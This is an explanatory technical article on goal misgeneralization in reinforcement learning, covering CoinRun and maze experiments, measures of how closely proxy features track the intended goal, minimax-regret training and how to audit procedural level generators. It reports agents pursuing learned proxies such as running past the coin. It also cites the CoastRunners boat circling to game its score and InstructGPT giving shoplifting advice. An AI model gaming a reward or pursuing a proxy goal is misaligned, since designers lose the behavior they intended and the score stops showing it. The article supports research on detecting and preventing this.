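# Finding which training features are confounded with an agent's intended goal

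## How a training environment can reward two goals at once

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for some of what it does. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that rewarded behavior becomes more frequent. If two things always occur together in the environment, such as an object and the place where it stands, the agent can learn to pursue either one and earn the same reward, so researchers can't tell from the training score which one it learned.

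The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. OpenAI built it to study a different problem, whether agents memorize the levels they train on. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes a program that generates the levels at random and an agent that trained on roughly two million of them, seeing each exactly once. The levels vary enormously, but each has a single coin, always at the end, which is the only source of reward. A level stops when the agent collects the coin, dies, or uses up 1,000 time steps.

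In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was worth 10 points and always sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random reachable places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but generally ran to the end of the level without going for the coin. They missed it less often than the researchers calculated an agent blind to the coin would, so they may not have ignored it entirely. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and also tried making the coin invisible. This hardly changed the agent's average reward, which suggests that it had been running into coins by accident.

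A *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into actions. The *training distribution* is the range of situations that occur in training and how often each occurs. A *distribution shift* is a change in that range after training, such as moving the coin. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to pursue, which in CoinRun is collecting the coin. The *learned goal* is the goal that best explains what the trained agent does, including in situations unlike its training. This definition describes behavior and doesn't assume that the network represents a goal internally.

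A *proxy* is a feature or goal that occurs with the intended goal in training but may not elsewhere. A feature is *confounded* with the intended goal if the two vary together so closely in training that reward distinguishes them little or not at all. For example, being at the right-hand end of a CoinRun level is confounded with being at the coin. A *decorrelation test* runs the trained agent in situations designed so that such features no longer occur together. Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin.

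### What goal misgeneralization requires

*Goal misgeneralization* means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy for the intended goal. An agent that gets stuck or flails after a distribution shift has also failed to generalize, but it has lost its skills.

Langosco and colleagues give a formal version of the distinction. Take a trajectory τ, meaning a record of what the policy did, and ask how probable it is under two kinds of explanation. One treats the policy as an agent maximizing some reward function R, and averages over the possible reward functions:

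p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

Here η(R) is the prior weight on each reward function. The other treats the policy as a "device", a fixed rule with no goal, and averages over such rules in the same way to get p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average.

They checked this in a small grid world. For a policy that walked to the place where the goal used to be, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means more probable), so the calculation classified it as goal-directed. For a policy that had memorized one route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the figures were 72 and 69, slightly favoring the device explanation. The calculation becomes intractable in larger environments, and a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose, so in practice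 researchers judge from behavior. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, because otherwise its failure might only show that it lacks a skill.

When should anyone expect this to happen? Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions:

1. The training environment is diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Without that diversity, agents tend to memorize action sequences, and these stop working after a shift.
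2. Some proxy correlates with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it in the new environment. This follows from the agent's good training score: whatever it was pursuing must have gone along with reward there.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are weak, since nearly every real task needs diverse training and complex environments are full of proxies. The conditions are also not sufficient, because an environment can meet both and still produce an agent that goes for the coin. The outcome depends mostly on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favor proxies that are simpler to detect than the intended goal or that occur more often. Inspecting the environment can therefore identify *candidate features*, which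 are possible bases for the learned goal, but it doesn't establish that the agent learned any of them.

### When two goals share their best policies

In the extreme case, two goals have the same set of optimal policies on every distribution available for training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) says that such a training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between the two goals.

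In CoinRun, one reward function could reward touching the coin and another could reward reaching the right-hand end of the level. Every training level has the coin at the end, so the same policies are best under both. The functions can differ in other ways. For example, the second could give partial credit to an agent that dies halfway along, and the ambiguity would remain as long as the best policies stayed the same.

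Ambiguity does no harm if the two goals also agree everywhere else. Friedl and colleagues therefore define a second property. A goal *substantially diverges* from the intended one if, on some distribution, every policy optimal for it does very badly on the intended goal. Suppose the coin sits on a side ledge halfway through the level. The best policies for reaching the end will skip it, because the detour takes time and touching the coin would end the level early.

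They then prove that a training method may output an agent that misgeneralizes if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, and the method may output any agent that is fully capable on the training distributions. The assumption about the method matters a lot because real training algorithms have inductive biases that favor some capable agents over others. The result shows that training performance alone cannot guarantee that an agent will generalize correctly, but it gives no estimate of how likely misgeneralization is.

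A single training level with the coin halfway along would be enough to break exact ambiguity. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem persists when such levels are present but rare. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best achievable return on the intended goal by more than a set amount C. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there never discourages the proxy.

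If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that perfectly pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other 99% and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could stop at that policy. If the policy is then deployed where 90% of levels are distinguishing, with C at 0.5, it falls more than 0.45 short of the best achievable average in the worst case that the theorem allows. This doesn't show that real training ends up at such a policy. Langosco and colleagues' agents did far better once even a small share of training levels had randomly placed coins.

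### Why a correct reward does not settle the goal

The reward in CoinRun was right, even though the agent failed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agent receives the reward if and only if it collects the coin, which is exactly what the designers wanted.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the agent to win races, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and they assumed that the score would reflect finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats, and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. This is an example of *reward misspecification*, in which the reward itself favors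 behavior that the designers do not want.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by scoring the bad behavior with the training reward. The circling boat scores very well, while the CoinRun agent that runs past a coin scores nothing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same distinction, calling the specification incorrect in the first case and underspecified in the second. Bengio and colleagues use the terms somewhat differently, naming under-specification as a frequent cause of misspecified goals too. They also note that both failures can occur in one system.

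In a toy example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns the wrong preferences from correct data. It learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices, by finding weights for cost, number of stops and flying at night that reproduce them. Alice mildly prefers cheap flights (a weight of −1 on cost), dislikes night flights (−3) and strongly dislikes stops (−5). In both training choices, she took the only non-stop flight on the list. A heavy penalty on stops is enough to explain that, so the other two weights can vary widely. Along with that penalty, the assistant learns weights of +1 for cost and +2 for night flights. These weights reproduce both choices, but they then lead it to book her an expensive night flight.

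When a model is trained on human feedback, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from faulty feedback. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training contained mostly innocent questions, then "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did, and this would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. Settling it would require checking how labelers scored such answers.

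### Association and reliance

To find the feature behind a learned goal, researchers need to know which features correlate with reward in the training data and which of those the trained agent uses. Each method for finding confounded features answers at most part of these two questions. Researchers can answer the first before training by examining the levels or the dataset. The second concerns *reliance*, a trained model's actual use of a feature, so answering it requires a trained model.

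Text classifiers give the clearest evidence that the answers differ. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high for pairs that contain the word "never" as for pairs that do not. This correlation exists in the dataset whether or not any model uses it.

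Ravuru and Srivastava tested which features models used by editing suspect features out of the text, keeping its meaning, and measuring whether the prediction changed. Of ten features associated with the labels, they confirmed that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, though both language models had trained on the same data. On a sentiment task, they found features associated with the labels but none that the model exploited. A list of associated features is therefore likely to include some that a given model does not use, and the unused features can differ between models.

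How well a feature predicts the right answer does not reliably show how much a network will rely on it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites earlier work in which networks systematically relied on one of two equally predictive features, and sometimes on the less predictive one. A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one color and shape, such as a red cross. Redness and cross shape predict reward equally well in that training, and nothing in the training objective determines which object the agent should choose when a new maze offers two unfamiliar objects.

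A decorrelation test directly examines what an agent relies on by creating a situation where the candidate goals require different behavior and recording what the agent does. However, the tester has to decide which features to separate. Moving the coin in CoinRun separates it from the end of the level, but leaves all the other features of the end of the level correlated with each other. Langosco and colleagues recognized that their agents might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply moving right, and they needed further experiments to distinguish the two. If nobody had thought of the wall, the first test would have looked conclusive. Sometimes an agent does something that no listed candidate predicts, which shows the tester that the list is incomplete but not what is missing.

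Conditions that never varied in training are the hardest candidates to list. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting where Alice prefers" led to the same bookings until she wanted video calls instead. A tester in 2019 could have varied the friend, the day and the hour, and the assistant would have booked a table under either goal.

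## Measuring how closely a feature tracks the intended goal

A correlation coefficient can't show how closely a feature tracks the intended goal if the feature never varies in training. The most thoroughly confounded feature in CoinRun is the coin's position, which is at the end of every training level. If an auditor generated 1,000 training levels and tried to correlate that position with the reward, the coefficient would be undefined, because the calculation divides by the spread of each variable and the coin's position has no spread.

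### Levels, states and episodes

The auditor can instead measure over states, meaning single moments of play. To do this, the auditor runs a policy in the levels and records at every time step whether the agent is at the right-hand end and whether it has just received the reward. Both now vary, so the coefficient is defined, but its value depends on which policy collected the states.

Suppose "at the right-hand end" means in the last tenth of the level. One policy takes 90 steps to get there and 10 more to reach the coin. Over its states, the correlation between being in the last tenth and receiving the reward is 0.30. A second policy spends 50 steps in the last tenth before touching the coin, and the correlation drops to 0.11. A third always dies early, so neither variable changes and the coefficient is undefined again. The levels are the same in all three cases, and so is the confounding,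 because going to the end always leads to the coin.

When the unit is a whole episode, the auditor records whether the agent reached the end and whether it got the coin. If the policy always succeeds, both values are again constant and their correlation is undefined. If it dies in 30% of levels, the correlation is exactly 1, but this mostly reflects survival, and having cleared the last obstacle would correlate with reward just as well. Even so, the episode is usually the better unit for studying goals, because a goal concerns where actions lead. The low coefficients over states came from moments when the agent was near the end but had not yet reached the coin. An agent heading for the end passes through those moments and gets the coin anyway.

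The choice of policy matters even more when the agent's actions change its surroundings. In a grid world that Shah and colleagues built, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. A shield destroys the monster that hits it. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so collecting shields is nearly always sensible. After that, trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters, which makes shields useless. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields at the expense of apples when it ran for 200 steps. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

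In another of their grid worlds, the agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. The chance of a new tree falls from about 29% with nine trees left to one in a million with none. An untrained agent rarely chops anything, so there are usually ten trees, and its experience fits "chop as fast as possible" as well as "chop sustainably". States with few trees, where the two goals require different behavior, become common only after the agent gets good at chopping. The agent then cut down every tree in most of its environments and earned almost nothing for a long period before it learned to chop sustainably. An audit of states from early training would have included very few where the two goals differ, so states should come from several policies, including competent ones.

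### Correlation and mutual information

The correlation between two variables X and Y is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

ρ(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures only linear association. For example, a corridor might have a reward at both ends, with the agent equally often at the left end, in the middle and at the right end. If the auditor codes these positions as −1, 0 and 1, their correlation with reward is 0, even though position completely determines reward.

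*Mutual information* covers such cases. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the result is in bits. Mutual information is zero only if the variables are independent. In the corridor it is 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the reward. The result needs to be compared with that maximum, which is low when rewards are rare. If the agent receives a reward in 1% of states, even a feature that predicts the reward perfectly scores only about 0.08 bits. Like correlation, mutual information also depends on the policy that collected the data.

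*Conditional mutual information* measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [ p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z)) ]

This can fail to separate a proxy from the intended goal, even though it seems suited to the task. An auditor could use it to ask whether the agent's position still predicts reward once it is known whether the agent is touching the coin. Suppose the position feature covers only the exact spot where the coin stands in training, and the auditor has collected 100,000 states.

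| Touching the coin | At the coin's usual spot | States | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,000 | 10 |
| Yes | No | 0 | Unknown |
| No | Yes | 0 | Unknown |
| No | No | 99,000 | 0 |

Whenever the agent touches the coin in training, the agent is at the usual spot, so its position adds no information about reward once coin contact is known. The conditional mutual information between position and reward, given coin contact, is therefore 0. The auditor can't conclude from this that position is harmless, because swapping the features also gives 0, and the same reasoning would make the coin irrelevant. Both values are 0 because the cells for states with one feature but not the other are empty. A regression can't separate the features either, since it fits the data equally well however it splits the 10 points between them. Some software adds a small count to empty cells so that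 it can return a number, but the result then depends on the count added.

The number of observations in those two cells is therefore worth reporting before any coefficient. If there are enough of them, conditioning shows clearly that the coin earns the points, because states with the coin somewhere else have a reward of 10 and states at the usual spot without the coin have a reward of 0. In CoinRun, though, the auditor could have learned this by reading the reward code. None of these three measures shows how much reward an agent would lose by heading for the usual spot instead of the coin; the correlation, for example, would be the same if the coin were worth 1,000 points.

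### The reward that a proxy policy loses

For goals, the most important measure is the expected reward that a policy would lose in training by pursuing the proxy perfectly. The larger this loss, the more reward the agent could gain by abandoning the proxy. If the loss is zero, training gives the agent no reason to change.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a formal version of this, *expected regret*. For a policy π, a goal R and a level θ, it is

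G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

where V^R is the average return under that goal, with later rewards counting slightly less. The first term is the best return that any policy could achieve in the level. Averaging the difference over training levels gives the expected loss.

Take a version of CoinRun in which the coin is worth 10 points and 2% of training levels are distinguishing, with the coin somewhere off the direct route to the end. Suppose that a policy that always runs to the end hits the coin by accident in 40% of those levels. It misses the coin in the other 60%, so its loss per episode is

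0.02 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.12 points.

The 40% is hypothetical. An auditor could estimate the real figure by making the coin invisible and counting how often the agent still touches it. The calculation also assumes that the best policy always gets the coin and that an agent that misses it loses all 10 points. The second assumption is realistic for this game. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that goes to the end of the level without the coin and gets nothing when time runs out.

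A loss of 0.12 points is hard to notice. Suppose two agents each die in about 10% of levels, so their returns are mostly 10 and sometimes 0, with a standard deviation of 3. If a researcher compares their averages over 1,000 episodes each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.13, which is larger than the loss. Reducing the standard error to 0.06, half the loss, would take about 5,000 episodes each. A training algorithm learns from far more episodes, but a person watching the score could easily mistake the proxy policy for a perfect one.

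To calculate the loss, an auditor needs the best achievable return in each level and a policy that pursues the proxy. The auditor can script the policy if the proxy is simple, or train an agent with the proxy as its reward. In small mazes, an algorithm can find the best return exactly. For a mouse looking for cheese, Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed the length d of the shortest path and took the best return to be 0.999^(d−1). In a harder game where the mouse collects keys to open chests, their program compared 21,600 possible orders of collection in each level. Few realistic environments allow an exact calculation. As a fallback, the researchers used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level, which underestimates the loss if the agent has never done well there.

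A proxy can also have several best policies, some more harmful than others. If walls cut a mouse off from the corner of the maze, every policy is equally good at the goal "go to the corner", including one that eats the cheese and one that avoids it. This is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues formally call a level only "possibly" distinguishing. An auditor can report the loss for both the most and the least harmful of these policies.

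Counting the levels where the proxy and the goal are in different places can mislead, because some of those levels may be unsolvable. In the maze game with cheese, walls made about 7% of the levels with randomly placed cheese impossible to solve. These levels look like exceptions to the confounding, but no policy can get any reward in them, so an agent loses no reward by going to the wrong place.

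### What an audit without exceptions can rule out

Suppose an auditor generates 500 random levels and finds the coin at the end in all of them. If the generator places the coin elsewhere with probability p, the chance of seeing no exceptions is (1 − p)^500. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 0.006. The audit therefore rules out rates above roughly 0.6% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

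If no exceptions turn up, the upper limit on their rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of levels checked, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 levels. Langosco and colleagues trained most of their agents on 100,000 levels, where a rate of 0.6% would mean about 600 distinguishing levels. With the same 40% rate of accidental hits, the proxy policy would lose 0.036 points per episode. An agent might or might not learn from so small a difference, but the auditor shouldn't describe the two features as perfectly confounded after checking only 500 levels.

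The bound holds only if the auditor draws levels independently from the generator used in training. Five hundred frames from one level count as one level. The bound also applies to a single feature chosen in advance, so an auditor who searches through many features at once needs to correct for that. It limits how often exceptions occur, but not how many points the agent loses in each one. If the agent lost 1,000 points instead of 10 for missing the goal in a rare level, an exception rate of 0.6% could still mean an average loss of up to 6 points per episode.

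### Moving the coin and the cheese during training

Langosco and colleagues tested how much the association has to weaken before agents learn the intended goal. They trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. When that share was just 2%, the agents went for the coin far more reliably in test levels where its position was random, and larger shares helped further. The researchers counted deaths and getting stuck separately, to distinguish a lack of skill from running past the coin.

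In the 2% condition, a policy of running to the end could lose at most 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points per episode on average, whatever the rate of accidental hits. So in this game, a penalty of no more than 2% of the available reward was enough to change what most agents learned. The experiment included no share between 0 and 2%, so a smaller share might also be enough.

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could move rather than how often. They chose its position at random within the rightmost 20% of the level, in steps of a tenth of the level's length. Agents trained this way went for the coin wherever it was in test levels, even near the start. This result is an average over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each. It's encouraging for anyone designing a training environment, because the agents went for the coin even in parts of the level where it never appeared during training.

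The same approach worked much less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agent got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which they found somewhat surprising.

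One possible explanation is that the growing region penalized one proxy but not another. A mouse that goes to the exact corner and stays there misses the cheese in many of these levels, but a mouse that goes to the upper right part of the maze and then looks for cheese nearby loses almost nothing, because the cheese is always in that part. The experiment doesn't establish that the agents did this, but it illustrates why an auditor should calculate the loss separately for each version of a proxy, including combinations such as "go to this area, then look for the object".

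A later experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues supports this. They trained agents on a mix of levels, some with the cheese in the corner and others with it somewhere in a square block around the corner. When they tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze, those given standard training did poorly at every block size tried. It is unclear why CoinRun agents generalized so much better from small movements of the coin. The games, training algorithms and networks all differ, so "rightmost 20%" isn't a rule that carries over to other environments.

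### How rare distinguishing levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* using two distributions of levels, one for training and one for deployment. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The researchers worry most about the case where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

The first theorem generalizes the earlier example, in which α was 1% and β was 90%. If α is no larger than ε and training stops within ε of the best achievable average, the resulting policy can be one that perfectly pursues the proxy.

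They built three maze games to see when training produces such a policy, and varied α from 1 level in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The standard method, *domain randomization*, draws training levels at random from a fixed mixture. They then tested each agent on 256 levels, almost all of which were distinguishing.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels needed with standard training |
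|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so they had kept their skills but were using them to pursue the proxy. CoinRun needed a share of at most 2%, while Cheese in the Corner needed about five times as much, even though the proxy in both games is the place where the reward usually sits.

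The threshold also depends on how long the agent trains. In Cheese on a Dish, agents that saw 1 distinguishing level in 1,000 still went for the dish after 200 million steps, but gradually stopped with further training. This fits the theorem, since longer training should bring an agent closer to the best achievable average. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, extra training helped less and less, and even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the alternative methods described below achieved in 200 million.

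Another experiment varied how easy the proxy was to see. The agent in Cheese on a Dish sees the maze as a stack of grids. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish. With only one dish grid, standard training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding copies made training much more likely to produce an agent that went for the dish. The copies changed neither the levels nor the rewards, so going for the dish lost the same amount of reward in each condition. Reward loss measures how strongly training penalizes a proxy, but the penalty needed to keep an agent from learning that proxy depends on the agent.

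#### Training on the levels with the greatest loss

Since a proxy policy loses reward only in distinguishing levels, a method that looks for levels with a large loss should find them, even if nobody has thought of the proxy. This is the idea behind *minimax expected regret*, which chooses the policy whose loss is smallest on the worst possible distribution of levels:

min_π max_Λ G^R(π; Λ)

Here Λ is a distribution of levels that an adversary chooses to maximize the loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best return in deployment, however common distinguishing levels are there. This holds because one policy can be optimal in every level if the agent can see the whole level, so the minimum worst-case loss is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε on any distribution, including the one in deployment.

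The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant about the level, because there may then be no policy that is optimal in every level. The guarantee also requires the reward to be correct in the rare levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

Real training methods only approximate the ideal adversary. The methods in these experiments store 4,096 levels with high estimated loss and train the agent on them repeatedly. One of them, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels to produce similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, standard training failed when 1% of levels were distinguishing, but all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese. With exact calculations of the best return, ACCEL worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

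ACCEL did much worse when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own record. In Keys and Chests, levels that distinguished the feature from the intended goal had few chests, so agents rarely did well in them by chance. The estimated loss in those levels was therefore too low, and ACCEL performed worse than standard training. In Cheese in the Corner, the researchers moved the cheese to 122 positions in a single maze. A few agents reached it in most positions but failed in others, which an average score would not have revealed.

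Selecting levels with low returns, instead of levels with a large loss, failed altogether. In Cheese in the Corner, this method filled about 80% of its store of levels with mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese, and the agents didn't learn to solve even ordinary levels.

The level generator also limits a search for large losses. If the generator never produces a level that distinguishes the feature from the goal, a method that only replays or slightly alters its levels won't find one. ACCEL overcame this when the researchers allowed its edits to move the cheese independently of the corner or the dish, or to change the numbers of keys and chests. However, they could design those edits because they already knew which features to separate.

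## Auditing a procedural level generator

When nobody knows in advance which features training needs to separate, a good place to look for them is the *level generator*, the program that creates the levels. It draws the properties of each level at random, but if its code always puts two things together, they occur together in every training level. *DiscoGen* (2026), which applies procedural generation to machine learning research tasks, explains that a small number of configuration variables defines each level. In a maze game, these might be the size of the maze, the layout of the walls and the position of the cheese.

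### How a generator builds a level

A generator starts from a *seed*, a number that determines all of its random draws. OpenAI's CoinRun generator always builds the same level from the same seed, and there are 2³² seeds, or about 4.3 billion. Generators often draw general settings first, use them to work out the details, and then place the objects. Here is an invented generator for a simple platform game:

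```
difficulty = random whole number from 1 to 3
sections   = random whole number from difficulty to difficulty + 2
enemies    = random whole number from difficulty to difficulty + 2
background = random choice of 20 pictures
length     = 10 × sections
start_x    = 0
coin_x     = length
```

The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, because the code computes its coordinate from the level's length. That coordinate varies between 10 and 50, so someone looking at a table of levels might think that the generator randomizes the coin's position.

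### The audit procedure

An auditor can work through a generator in five steps:

1. List every random draw and every constant in the code, including default settings and any options that the training script sets.
2. Sort the properties of a level into four groups. An *independent* property has a draw of its own that nothing else affects, like the background above. *Jointly drawn* properties share a draw or depend on the same earlier one, like the numbers of sections and enemies. A *derived* property follows from others by calculation, like the coin's coordinate. A *fixed* property is the same in every level, like the starting point.
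3. Trace how each property affects the screen, the dynamics (how the game responds to actions), the reward and the end of the episode.
4. Generate a sample of levels and tabulate the properties in pairs, counting how often each combination occurs.
5. Run several policies in the levels and record what happens, to find associations that arise only through play.

An auditor can realistically read all the code for a small game. In *Procgen Benchmark*, OpenAI's suite of 16 games with generated levels, each game's own code is often shorter than 300 lines. The suite includes a newer version of CoinRun, which Langosco and colleagues modified for their experiments. The auditor also needs to check the options the games share, such as the one that centers the image on the agent.

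Sorting the properties explains the associations that later appear in the tables. In the invented generator, the numbers of sections and enemies have a correlation of 0.5 across all levels but no correlation among levels of the same difficulty, because both tend to rise with difficulty and nothing else connects them. The generator will eventually produce a level with many sections and few enemies, but never one where the coin is away from the end, so fixed and derived properties need the most attention.

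Tracing the properties shows which ones could matter to the agent. The reward code identifies what earns points, and the agent can use any other property as a cue if it affects the screen or the dynamics. The agent can't detect a property that affects neither. Most correlations between properties are harmless for the agent's goal. For example, the link between sections and enemies gives no information about where the coin is. An auditor should look mainly for properties that correlate with the position, appearance or availability of whatever earns the reward.

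#### Why the auditor should also generate levels

An auditor can sample levels to catch mistakes in reading the code and to settle conflicts between documents. In OpenAI's paper on CoinRun, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues say that training and test levels come from the same distribution. But in their instructions for running the code, they say that the command for measuring test performance draws only high-difficulty levels. An auditor could check which description applies to a particular experiment by generating levels with the training and test commands and comparing them.

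Many experiments train on a fixed set of seeds instead of drawing new levels throughout. A typical set has 500 seeds, according to the documentation of the US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark*, an extension of Procgen. Two Procgen options, the lowest seed and the number of levels, specify the set, so an auditor can generate exactly the levels used in training.

Small sets of levels contain accidental associations. Among 500 levels, the correlation between two independent properties has a standard error of about 0.045. If an auditor compares all 190 pairs of 20 properties, about 10 pairs will pass a 5% significance test even if all the properties are independent. An auditor who sampled the levels to learn about the generator should discount such results. But if the agent trained on those same 500 levels, the associations were present in training and the agent could have learned from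 them.

#### Associations that arise through play

For the last step, the auditor can use an untrained policy, a few scripted ones and agents saved at several stages of training. Procgen can save and restore a game's state, so different policies can continue from the same moment.

In CoinRun, the agent starts to the left of the coin, so the reward always comes after a long stretch of movement to the right. A table of level properties would leave out this movement, so the recordings should include the agent's speed and direction, the time elapsed, the objects it has picked up and how the episode ended. Recording these sometimes requires a small change to Procgen's code. The documentation shows how to do this for the number of keys an agent is holding, which the game tracks but doesn't normally report to the training program.

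### The candidate list for CoinRun

OpenAI's generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3 with equal probability. The difficulty then influences the number of sections, the length and height of each section, and the frequency of obstacles, so these properties are statistically dependent. The sections determine the level's total length. According to the US Army Research Lab, Procgen's version draws the background, the player's picture, the enemies' pictures and the platform difficulty independently of each other.

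The fixed properties matter most here. In Langosco and colleagues' training levels, the agent always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. The episode ends only when the agent touches the coin, dies, or runs out of time.

The agent sees a color image of 64 by 64 pixels, centered on itself. It doesn't receive its coordinates, so it can recognize the end of the level only by what appears on the screen or by what happens when it moves. Putting these facts together gives the following candidates:

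| Candidate goal | Why training doesn't separate it from reaching the coin | A change that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | The agent starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right | Put the coin to the left of the start |
| Reach the right-hand end | The coin is always there | Put the coin partway along, off the direct route |
| Reach the end wall | The wall is next to the coin | Put the wall and the coin in different places |
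| Get past all the obstacles | They are all between the start and the coin | Put some obstacles beyond the coin |
| End the episode early without dying | Only touching the coin does this | Add a harmless exit that earns no reward |
| Reach an object with the coin's color or shape | The coin is the only object that has it, if no other picture shares it | Add an object that shares only the color or only the shape |

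The backgrounds and the pictures of players and enemies aren't candidates, because they vary independently of where the coin is. They can still affect the agent's skill, for example if it fails to recognize an unfamiliar enemy.

Moving the coin doesn't show whether an agent that runs past it is heading for the end wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues separated these two possibilities by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time, which fits "move right" but not "go to the wall".

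The list also depends on the version of the game. The original CoinRun could paint two small squares in the upper left corner of the image to show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed, and OpenAI used this display for its reported results. An auditor of that version should add the square for horizontal speed to the list, since it shows rightward movement directly. Procgen's CoinRun leaves the squares out by default.

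OpenAI also built CoinRun-Platforms, a variant that would produce a different list. The generator scatters several coins across the platforms. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns 9 more. Moving right and reaching the end no longer guarantee any reward, but an agent that visits every platform will tend to collect all the coins, so "explore the whole level" becomes a candidate. Much of CoinRun's list does apply to Procgen's game Ninja, where collecting a mushroom at the end of each level earns a reward and ends the episode.

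### How filters create associations

Some generators check each finished level and discard unsuitable ones. Discarding levels can create an association between properties that the code draws independently, so an auditor who looked only at the random draws would miss the association.

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a level. The coin is on the left or the right, and a gap on the left is narrow or wide. All four combinations are equally likely, but the agent can't jump across the wide gap. A solvability filter therefore removes every level with the coin on the left and a wide gap.

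| Coin | Gap | Share before the filter | Share after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Narrow | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Left | Wide | 1/4 | 0 |
| Right | Narrow | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Right | Wide | 1/4 | 1/3 |

To calculate the correlation, let X be 1 for a right coin and 0 for a left one, and let Y be 1 for a wide gap and 0 for a narrow one. After the filter, X averages 2/3 and Y averages 1/3, and both are 1 in a third of the levels. The covariance is

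1/3 − (2/3 × 1/3) = 1/9.

Each variable has a variance of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so the filter raises the correlation from 0 to (1/9) / (2/9) = 0.5.

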